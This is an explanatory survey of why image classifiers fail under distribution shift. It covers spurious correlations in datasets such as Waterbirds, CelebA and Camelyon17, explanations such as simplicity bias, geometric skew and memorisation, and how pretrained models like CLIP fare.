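# Robustness of image classifiers to distribution shift, and how interpretability tools are used to improve it

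## What does it mean for an image classifier to fail under distribution shift?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". A neural network learns the classifier's rules from a training set of labeled pictures. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the classifier is used on. A classifier is robust if it stays accurate despite that difference.

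Many classifiers are not robust. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects some well-known cases. One network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Another classified an animal as a wolf because there was snow behind it, and a network for chest X-rays diagnosed pneumonia from markers that differed between hospitals instead of from the lungs. Such a network can look excellent on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, because they contain the same cues. The problem has several names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums). Delzer and Bender complain that researchers who use one name mostly cite others who use the same one.

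### From pixels to a label

The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the layer before it produced, beginning with the pixel values, and computes new ones. The vector of numbers that a layer computes from an image is the image's representation at that layer. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, write the whole classifier as two steps:

$$h = \phi(x), \qquad f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

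Here $x$ is the image, $\phi$ is the network up to but not including the last layer, and $h$ is the representation it outputs. The last layer is linear. Its matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each class, and multiplying a row by $h$ gives a weighted sum, which is the score of that class. The vector $b$ adds a constant to each score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose one entry of $h$ rises whenever there is water in the picture. If the "waterbird" row gives that entry a large positive weight, water alone will raise the "waterbird" score.

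A failure can come from either step. The feature extractor $\phi$ may compute nothing useful about the bird, or it may compute something useful but the last layer puts its weight on the wrong entries of its output.

Training sets the numbers inside $\phi$, $W$ and $b$, which together go by the symbol $\theta$. The ordinary method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function $\ell$ assigns each training image a penalty, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and training searches for the $\theta$ with the smallest average penalty over the $n$ training images:

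$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Every image has the same weight in the average training loss, so a type of image that makes up one percent of the training set contributes one percent of the terms, however much it may matter later. A low average loss is a good sign only for new images from the same distribution as the training images.

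### What can change

Distribution shift can change the images themselves. For example, iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras that differ in angle, lighting, background and vegetation (*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, 2025). A classifier trained on photographs from one set of cameras then has to identify animals in photographs from another. Researchers also create shifts artificially, for instance by adding noise to clean test images. However, a model that withstands these artificial corruptions can still fail on a different dataset, as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications.

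Class frequencies can also change. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) notes that disease prevalence differs markedly between CheXpert and Chest-Xray14, two collections of chest X-rays from different hospitals. A classifier trained where a disease is rare will tend to miss it where it is common. The two collections also differ in image contrast and in the position from which the X-ray was taken. Outside the laboratory, class frequencies rarely change alone.

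Most work on misleading backgrounds and the like concerns a change in the proportions of groups. The sorts of picture stay the same and only the mix is different: waterbirds in front of a forest, say, are a rarity in training and common in use. Koh and colleagues express this with mixtures. If $P_g$ is the distribution of images within group $g$, then

$$P^{\mathrm{train}} = \sum_g q_g^{\mathrm{train}} P_g, \qquad P^{\mathrm{test}} = \sum_g q_g^{\mathrm{test}} P_g$$

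and the shift lies entirely in the weights $q_g$. They set this apart from the case in which test images come from a source that training never included, such as a new hospital. The border is blurry, as they admit, since a group can be present in training at a very low frequency.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, offer a finer breakdown. They treat an image as a set of core features $x_{\mathrm{core}}$, which represent the label, plus a list of attributes $a$, such as the background, and apply Bayes' rule:

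$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\mathrm{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\mathrm{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\mathrm{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which are assumed to be stable. The second measures how much more often an attribute appears with label $y$ than it does in general, and the third is the class frequency. When the second factor is far above one in training but equal to one in the test data, the classifier has learned to rely on an attribute that no longer helps predict the label. The scheme also covers attributes that are scarce in training or missing from it, and six of the twelve datasets examined combine two or more of these problems.

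### Waterbirds, and how to score a classifier on it

A shift in group proportions is easier to study when we know exactly which correlation is in the data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the now widely used Waterbirds dataset, in which the type of bird is correlated with the background. They started from bird photographs that came with the species and a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background, either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation set, which is used to choose training settings, and in the test set,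 they split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

The bird's shape is a core feature, a property of the image that determines the label. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute in causal terms, as one that correlates with the label but has no causal relationship to it. Other papers call a spurious feature a confounder, an artifact or a shortcut.

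A group consists of all images that share one label $y$ and one value $a$ of the spurious feature, so $g = (y, a)$. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, in which the usual correlation is broken and which are rare in training. Write $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ for the share of images in group $g$ that the classifier labels correctly, $q_g$ for the group's share of the data, and $G$ for the number of groups. Three scores follow:

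- average accuracy: $\sum_g q_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g$
- average group accuracy: $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$
- worst-group accuracy: $\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$

A classifier that uses only the background would predict "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land. The table uses training counts from *ExMap* (2024) and test counts from *SwordBench* (2026). The training counts agree with the total of 4,795 and the smallest group of 56 in Sagawa and colleagues' description.

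| Group | Training images | Test images | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | all correct |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | all wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | all wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | all correct |

On the training set, the classifier gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images right, an average accuracy of 95%, even though it uses no information about the bird itself. Its average group accuracy is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A program that ignores the image and always answers "landbird" would have an average accuracy of 77% and the same two group scores, so an average group accuracy of 50% on a two-class task is no better than always giving the same answer.

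The background-only classifier is right on half of the test set (2,897 of 5,794 images). The birds hardly differ between the two sets, and waterbirds make up 23% of the training set and 22% of the test set. But the link between background and bird changes. Of the images with water in them, 85% show a waterbird in the training set, compared with 22% in the test set.

Worst-group accuracy is popular in large part because it is a lower bound on overall accuracy for any mix of the same groups. Overall accuracy is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Sagawa and colleagues make the equivalent argument for the loss. The bound holds only for the groups that somebody thought to define, and only as long as the pictures within each group stay the same. Delzer and Bender prefer average group accuracy as their main score because, they argue, it makes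 no assumption about which group matters most.

Real networks do better than a classifier that uses only the background, but average accuracy hides how small the improvement is. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it fitted the Waterbirds training set perfectly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, about two points more than the background alone would give, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. Average accuracy can stay high because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training images, so a network that gets every one of them wrong loses only 1.2 points.

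Average accuracies from different papers are not always comparable, because papers compute the average differently. Sagawa and colleagues measure accuracy on each test group and then weight the groups by their shares of the skewed training set, so the background-only classifier would score 95% even though it gets half the test images wrong. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues, 2025) instead reports the plain fraction of test images classified correctly, which is 87.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. That model's worst-group accuracy, 65.0%, is somewhat higher than the 60.0% above, yet its average is almost ten points lower. The weighting probably accounts for most of that gap.

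Small groups also make scores noisy. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for an ERM model with better-tuned settings, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, even though the test set's minority groups were enlarged. A one-point difference between two methods on this dataset is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

### Two datasets with correlations nobody pasted in

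CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations. In the usual version of the task, the label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, since most of the blond celebrities are women. The training set has 162,770 images, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images, or 0.9%. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model had an accuracy of 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group, which is lower than the 50% expected from random guessing. Researchers can't balance the test set by compositing more images of blond men, as they can with the bird images. Delzer and Bender add that the annotations are known to be inconsistent and partly wrong, so some of the model's apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

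Camelyon17 consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, and the task is to tell whether a patch contains tumour tissue. The version that Koh and colleagues prepared has 455,954 patches from five hospitals. Each patch measures 96 by 96 pixels and counts as tumour if pathologists marked any pixel in its central 32 by 32 square as tumour. Three hospitals supply the training patches and the other two are held out. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) explains that the hospitals all use the same stain, but slight differences in the stain and the staining procedure give the patches slightly different colours.

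An image classifier can do worse on images from hospitals it wasn't trained on. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network with ordinary ERM training scored 96.6% on validation patches from the three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the two held-out hospitals. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that tumour and normal patches are balanced both in training and at the hospital used as the official test set, so class frequencies don't explain the drop, at least at that hospital.

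In this form, Camelyon17 is a case of changed inputs, with no minority group. Delzer and Bender turned it into a group problem. They kept two hospitals, one with pinkish slides and one with more purple ones, and drew the training images so that 98% of the healthy patches came from one and 98% of the tumour patches from the other. A classifier that used only colour would have 98% average accuracy on such data but zero worst-group accuracy. A similar split could arise in practice if one hospital mainly screened healthy people while another specialised in treating cancer. The set-up is much harsher than Waterbirds. Delzer and Bender's training set has 800 images, with 8 in each minority group, and the validation set has 2 in each, so validation accuracy on a minority group can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

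Interpretability is the attempt to explain, in terms a person can follow, which features of an image a network uses and how they lead to its answer. The group scores are useful only after someone has identified the spurious feature and labelled the images for it. Interpretability might help because it could in principle reveal that a network relies on a forest or a purple stain before anyone suspects it, and perhaps show which part of the network needs repair.

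## Why do classifiers learn the correlated feature instead of the intended one?

Networks trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds rely heavily on the background, even though a network that used only the bird could in principle label every training image correctly and one that used only the background would get 5% of them wrong. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same network. The explanations lead to different predictions about when the failure occurs, and therefore to different ways of preventing it.

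### Several rules fit the same pictures

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same distribution, but fails when the distribution changes. In the paper's toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with this layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

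At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures shows that shape is the intended rule.

The dataset therefore makes a shortcut possible. The rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into how it learns. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have used position in the toy example. The standard classification loss also encourages networks to stop learning once they have found one simple predictor. More data rarely removes the shortcut, since cows stand on grass in large photo collections for the same reason as in small ones.

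This account predicts that a network will take some shortcut if one is available, but not which one. The authors compare shortcut learning to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, and they acknowledge that this does not explain what makes one rule easier than another for a network.

### The choice can depend on the random seed

Sometimes a spurious feature carries information that the core features lack. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network for classifying skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The surgeons may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the most accurate model for such photographs has to use the ink. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in its setting,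 some reliance on the spurious feature can lower the error as long as the distribution stays the same. In these cases the problem comes from the data, so we should expect every well-trained model to have it.

D'Amour and colleagues argue that many failures instead come from underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out images from the training distribution. The data then don't determine which model is right, so the one returned depends on arbitrary details of training. If they are right, two networks with the same training data and the same test accuracy should fail differently on shifted images.

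They tested the prediction on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then tested all 50 on ImageNet photographs corrupted at the strongest setting and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

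| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The copies' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. Copies of a larger network with far more pre-training were more accurate on average, but their accuracy still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed, compared with 0.1 points on ordinary images.

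The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in diabetics varied more on images from a camera type missing from training than on the standard test set, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). The authors also checked whether copies of a network that classifies skin conditions differed more within particular skin types than chance would produce. One of the four types gave p = 0.03 and the other three showed no such effect. This is weak evidence, and the authors describe the analysis as exploratory.

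Underspecification explains the spread in the table better than it explains the averages. All 50 networks did badly on ObjectNet, and by nearly the same amount. If the data fit both features equally well and only the seed determined which one a network learned, some of the 50 should have learned the intended feature and done better. Something other than the seed must push all the networks toward the correlated feature.

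### Networks learn the simpler feature

One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes this measurable by defining a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as well as possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples have a value above zero and all negative ones a value below it, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the axis (a "5-slab").

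The paper's best-known experiment uses images made of two halves. The top half is a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, and the bottom half is a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects. Images in one class show a zero above a car, and those in the other show a one above a truck. Either half is enough to determine the label. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

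Shah and colleagues trained four standard networks on the combined images, then shuffled either the digits or the vehicle photographs among the test images so that the shuffled half no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs left their outputs essentially unchanged. The networks had learned to classify the images by their digits and essentially ignore the vehicles.

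In synthetic data with one linear feature and 249 slab features, the networks again used only the linear one. They were able to learn the slabs, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the linear feature was removed.

In another experiment, closer to Waterbirds, the authors made the linear feature unreliable, so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, and included several 7-slab features that each predicted the label perfectly. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had evidently fitted most of the training examples that could not be classified from the linear feature, but in a way that did not generalize to new ones.

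Simplicity bias predicts that a network will use the background if it is easier to separate than the object, even when the object predicts the label better. Theory supports this for small networks. Shah and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, training makes the weights on a linear feature larger than those on a 3-slab feature by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a core feature that depends on whether two inputs agree, which no linear boundary can capture. Earlier work had shown that a two-layer network can learn this rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. That many examples are no longer enough once a linear spurious feature is present.

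Findings differ on the role of the training algorithm. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that training favours shortcuts when each step uses all the images, but core features when each step uses a small random batch. The argument assumes that a network contains separate subnetworks for different features. Its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the XOR result, in which a network trained on small batches still learns the shortcut first, or with the 7-slab experiment, in which Shah and colleagues tried a range of batch sizes and found none that helped.

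The main weakness of the simplicity account is that researchers have measured simplicity only in data they designed to contain a simpler feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier evidence came from semi-synthetic images because there was no general definition of a feature. Their own rigorous definition covers networks with one hidden layer. A bamboo forest is plausibly simpler than the outline of a gull, but nobody has measured the difference. Shah and colleagues present the idea that spurious features in real data are simpler as a hypothesis.

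Total neglect of the harder feature is probably also an extreme case. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, mention evidence that ordinary training learns core features even where it favours spurious ones. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, layer by layer, and found the damage spread through the whole network. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and the late layers mostly by losing the core one. The balance varied enough that the authors advise fitting any layer-by-layer repair to the dataset and architecture.

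Simplicity bias can do harm even when the data contains no shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on one group merely because that group is more complex for it to learn, even if the groups are the same size. Balancing the data by group size would therefore not close such a gap.

### Skewed data can mislead even on an easy task

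Classifiers can rely on a spurious feature, such as the background, even when the core feature is just as simple and more reliable, so simplicity alone does not explain their choice of feature. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found this reliance in tasks where the core feature always gives the right label and can separate the classes with a linear boundary, while the spurious feature is right only part of the time.

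Their analysis concerns linear classifiers, which work like the last layer of a network. The two labels are +1 and −1, so multiplying a score by the true label gives a positive number when the answer is correct. Of all the classifiers for which this product is at least 1 on every training image, the maximum-margin classifier has the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This classifier matters because gradient descent, the usual training method of repeatedly adjusting the weights to lower the loss, approaches it in the long run when a linear model can fit all the data.

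In the simplest version of the task, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background entirely, however rare the minority images are. Let the core feature have size 1 and the background size $B$, with weights $c$ and $s$. A margin of at least 1 requires $c + Bs \ge 1$ on the majority images and $c - Bs \ge 1$ on the minority images. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are $c = 1$ and $s = 0$. This version of the task therefore doesn't explain why classifiers trained on real images rely on the background.

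Part of the answer is what Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew. In real images the core feature is not a single number but a pattern spread over many dimensions, and the authors observed that the weights needed to fit it grow as the training set grows. (They don't prove this, but suspect that larger sets contain more odd and difficult images.) Suppose that fitting all the images by their core features takes weights of norm $\|w_{\mathrm{all}}\|$, and that fitting only the minority images takes $\|w_{\min}\|$. A classifier can then save a great deal by letting the background handle the majority and using the core features only for the few exceptions. With $\rho = \|w_{\min}\| / \|w_{\mathrm{all}}\|$ and a background of size 1, the background weight satisfies

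$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

If $\rho$ is 0.01, the background weight is at least 0.8. Swapping the background on a typical image then lowers the score by at least 1.6, from about 1 to about $-0.6$ or less, so the classifier gets the image wrong. As the groups approach equal size, $\rho$ approaches 1 and the upper limit forces the background weight towards zero.

The other part is statistical skew, which arises because nobody trains forever. At the start of training, all images have about the same loss and pull on the weights equally. If a fraction $p$ of the images have the usual background, the first steps push the background weight in proportion to $pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B$. For $p = 0.95$ that is $0.9B$, nearly as strong as if the background were always right. Later steps correct the mistake, but the loss is low by then and the steps are tiny. After training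 time $t$, the background's contribution relative to the core feature's is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{\ln t}$$

Halving a quantity that shrinks like $1/\ln t$ requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

A test of this effect in neural networks used two copies of a set of images, one in which a spurious feature matched the label and one in which it contradicted the label. The matching copy was then repeated until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Repetition adds no new images, so it cannot change the geometry. Networks trained on the repeated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced data, both for digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured line added.

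In another experiment, they tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and label. A ResNet trained on these photographs lost at least 20 points of accuracy when all the test images were green. They traced the loss to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which a person looking at the pictures would not see.

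Nagarajan and colleagues also show the converse, that a linear model trained on these easy tasks without either skew does not rely on the spurious feature. They do not claim this for deep networks, and they conclude that classifiers can fail through more than one mechanism even on the simplest tasks.

### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can also deal with minority images by memorising them one at a time.

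Suppose a linear model has a core feature of size 1 and a background feature of size 3, so that a majority image is $(1, 3)$ and a minority image is $(1, -3)$. If the training set contains only majority images, the smallest weights that give them a score of 1 are $(0.1, 0.3)$. These weights give a minority image a score of $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so the model misclassifies it.

Now add $k$ minority images to the training set. Give each a private noise coordinate of size 10, which is zero in every other image. It stands for the accidental details that make one photograph unlike any other. (The majority images have none, to keep the sums simple.) Let $n$ be the weight on each private coordinate. At the smallest-norm solution, every training image scores exactly 1:

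$$c + 3s = 1, \qquad c - 3s + 10n = 1$$

These give $c = 1 - 3s$ and $n = 0.6s$. The squared norm is therefore

$$(1-3s)^2 + s^2 + 0.36\,k\,s^2$$

and, with $r = k/100$, it is smallest at

$$s = \frac{3}{10 + 36r}$$

The model has put no weight on the accidental details of a new minority image, so the image's score is $c - 3s = 1 - 6s$. This score is negative when $s$ is above 1/6, that is, when $r$ is below 2/9.

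| Minority images in training | Core weight | Background weight | Score of a new minority image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.22 | −0.32 |
| 22 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.004 |
| 23 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

With 22 minority images or fewer, the model labels all its training images correctly but gets every new minority image wrong. Without private coordinates, a single minority image would force the background weight to zero, as in the puzzle above. The easier it is for the model to memorise, the more minority images are needed to prevent this failure. With private coordinates of size 20, the model would still fail with 88 minority images. If the background feature had size 1 instead of 3, one minority image would be enough to prevent the failure, even with memorisation.

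Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training image. The researchers trained models of many sizes with a reweighted loss, in which each group counts equally whatever its size. This weighting is meant to protect minority groups, but it did so only in small models. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the networks grew, training error fell to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%, although average accuracy improved. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training images did better than 42.4%.

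The calculation suggests why reweighting stops working. Counting a minority image ten times doesn't change the condition that it should score at least 1, so the smallest weights that satisfy all the conditions stay the same. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so memorisation can't be the whole reason ordinary training fails. A small model that can't memorise its exceptions may misclassify them because they contribute so little to the average loss.

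In Sagawa and colleagues' analysis, the model learns the background because it is less noisy than the core feature, not because it is larger. A model that uses the background has to memorise only the minority images, whereas one that uses the noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the images, which takes larger weights when the majority is big enough. Their formal proof covers only extreme cases, with fewer than one minority image in 2,000 (Waterbirds has one in 20). In their less extreme simulations, with 10% minority images, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. Large size no longer hurt performance when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the spurious feature with noise.

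If this explanation is right, discarding majority images should help a large network even though it shrinks the training set, because a model that uses the core feature then has less to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut CelebA down to equal groups, which left 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, far lower than that of large networks trained on the full dataset with reweighting. This is good evidence that, for a large network, the proportions of the groups matter more than the number of images.

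### Adversarial training can increase reliance on the background

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training defends against this by adding such changes to the training images. Many researchers had blamed adversarial examples on spurious features, and Shah and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they computed a single small change that would fool a network on all of the digit-and-vehicle images, 99.3% of the change fell on the digits. One might therefore hope that adversarial training would make a network rely less on shortcuts.

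Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on five benchmarks, including Waterbirds, and found that the adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds.

Their explanation again turns on the size of the weights. For a linear model with weights $\theta$ that predicts a number from normally distributed features, the loss under attack is

$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

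Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error, $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The last term penalises large weights, and the kind of attack determines how to measure them. If the attack's total squared change is limited (an $\ell_2$ attack), the penalty uses the ordinary norm, which is smaller when the model spreads its weight over several features. For example, if two features always agree, weights of $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ give the same output, but the first pair has a norm of 1 and the second 0.71. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by moving some weight to a background that agrees with the core feature most of the time.

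If the attack instead has a separate limit for each feature (an $\ell_\infty$ attack), the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for both pairs, so spreading weight across the two features doesn't lower the penalty. It does so only if the background feature is larger in scale than the core feature, because a small weight on it is then enough. The experimental results are consistent with this analysis, since reliance on the background rose more after $\ell_2$ training than after $\ell_\infty$ training.

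Shah and colleagues also tried adversarial training on their synthetic data. The networks combined more of the simple features but still ignored the complex ones. Both results suggest that robustness to one kind of change may not bring robustness to another. Moayeri and colleagues even found that a spurious correlation can make a network harder to attack, if the correlation also holds in the test images.

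### The dispute over texture

All of this assumes that we know which features networks find easy, which is still disputed for ordinary photographs. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by surface texture rather than shape. They made images in which the two cues conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for that image. Its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan, and the three together took up 99.9% of the probability, leaving almost none for any kind of cat. People mostly go by shape. The same architecture learned to use shape when trained on a stylised version of ImageNet, so the preference for texture is not inherent to the architecture.

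Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to tests that force a network to choose between two cues. Such tests show which cue the network follows when the two disagree, but not how much it relies on either in a normal image. They suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and measured how much people and networks depended on each. By this measure, CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and newer architectures and training methods considerably reduce that reliance.

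The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. The 2020 paper on shortcuts had already grouped "textures and other local structures" together and contrasted them with the overall shape of the object. On both accounts, the network relies heavily on small patches of the image. Part of the disagreement is about whether to call the contents of those patches texture or shape. The suppression test seems to be the better way to tell what a network uses on an unaltered photograph.

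Burgert and colleagues also found that the cues networks rely on depend on the field. Networks for everyday photographs rely most on shape, those for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture, and those for medical images rely more on colour. A purple stain is therefore a more likely shortcut in a pathology network than in a bird classifier, and a list of common shortcuts for one field may miss those in another.

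## Do large pretrained models still have the problem?

Many image classifiers now start from a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, rather than on a small, skewed dataset like Waterbirds. These models make fewer mistakes on unusual backgrounds than older ones, but they still make many more there than on familiar backgrounds. Some have also learned new shortcuts, such as relying on text in the picture.

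### How CLIP classifies without a training set

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from about 400 million images and their captions. An image encoder turns picture $i$ into a vector $v_i$, and a text encoder turns caption $j$ into a vector $u_j$. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product measures how closely they point in the same direction. You and colleagues write the probability that image $i$ belongs with caption $j$, out of a batch of $N$ captions, as

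$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v_i^\top u_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\beta\, v_i^\top u_k)}$$

where $\beta$ controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. Training adjusts both encoders to make this probability high for the true pairs, and does the same in the other direction, from caption to image.

To classify a picture, the user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task. In the earlier notation $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, $h$ is the image vector, the rows of $W$ are the caption vectors multiplied by $\beta$, and $b$ is zero. This last layer is built from the captions, so the skewed Waterbirds training set cannot affect it.

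The web images can still teach CLIP the same correlation. Any cue that helps pick the right caption lowers the training loss, and a lake makes a caption about a duck more likely than one about a woodpecker. Small changes in similarity can change the answer. Suppose $\beta$ is 100 and a picture has similarity 0.30 to the waterbird caption and 0.27 to the other. The probability of "waterbird" is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%. If a forest background lowers the first similarity to 0.26, the probability falls to 27%.

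### Why CLIP looked robust

CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from comparisons with networks trained on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues in 2020, and *Accuracy on the Line* in 2021, found that accuracy on a shifted test set closely tracks accuracy on the ordinary one. If we plot one against the other, most networks lie near a line. CLIP was well above it. Researchers call the height above the line effective robustness:

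$$\text{effective robustness} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shifted}} - L(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Here $L$ is the line fitted to standard networks. If networks with 75% ordinary accuracy usually score 55% on the shifted set, one that scores 65% has an effective robustness of 10 points.

One explanation was that CLIP's training data are more varied, and another was that they overlap with the test sets. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) cites earlier work that found previous benchmarks for distribution shift in CLIP's training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues, who wrote the paper, add that the usual shifted test sets were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, so a model trained on other data may avoid those weaknesses and have different ones.

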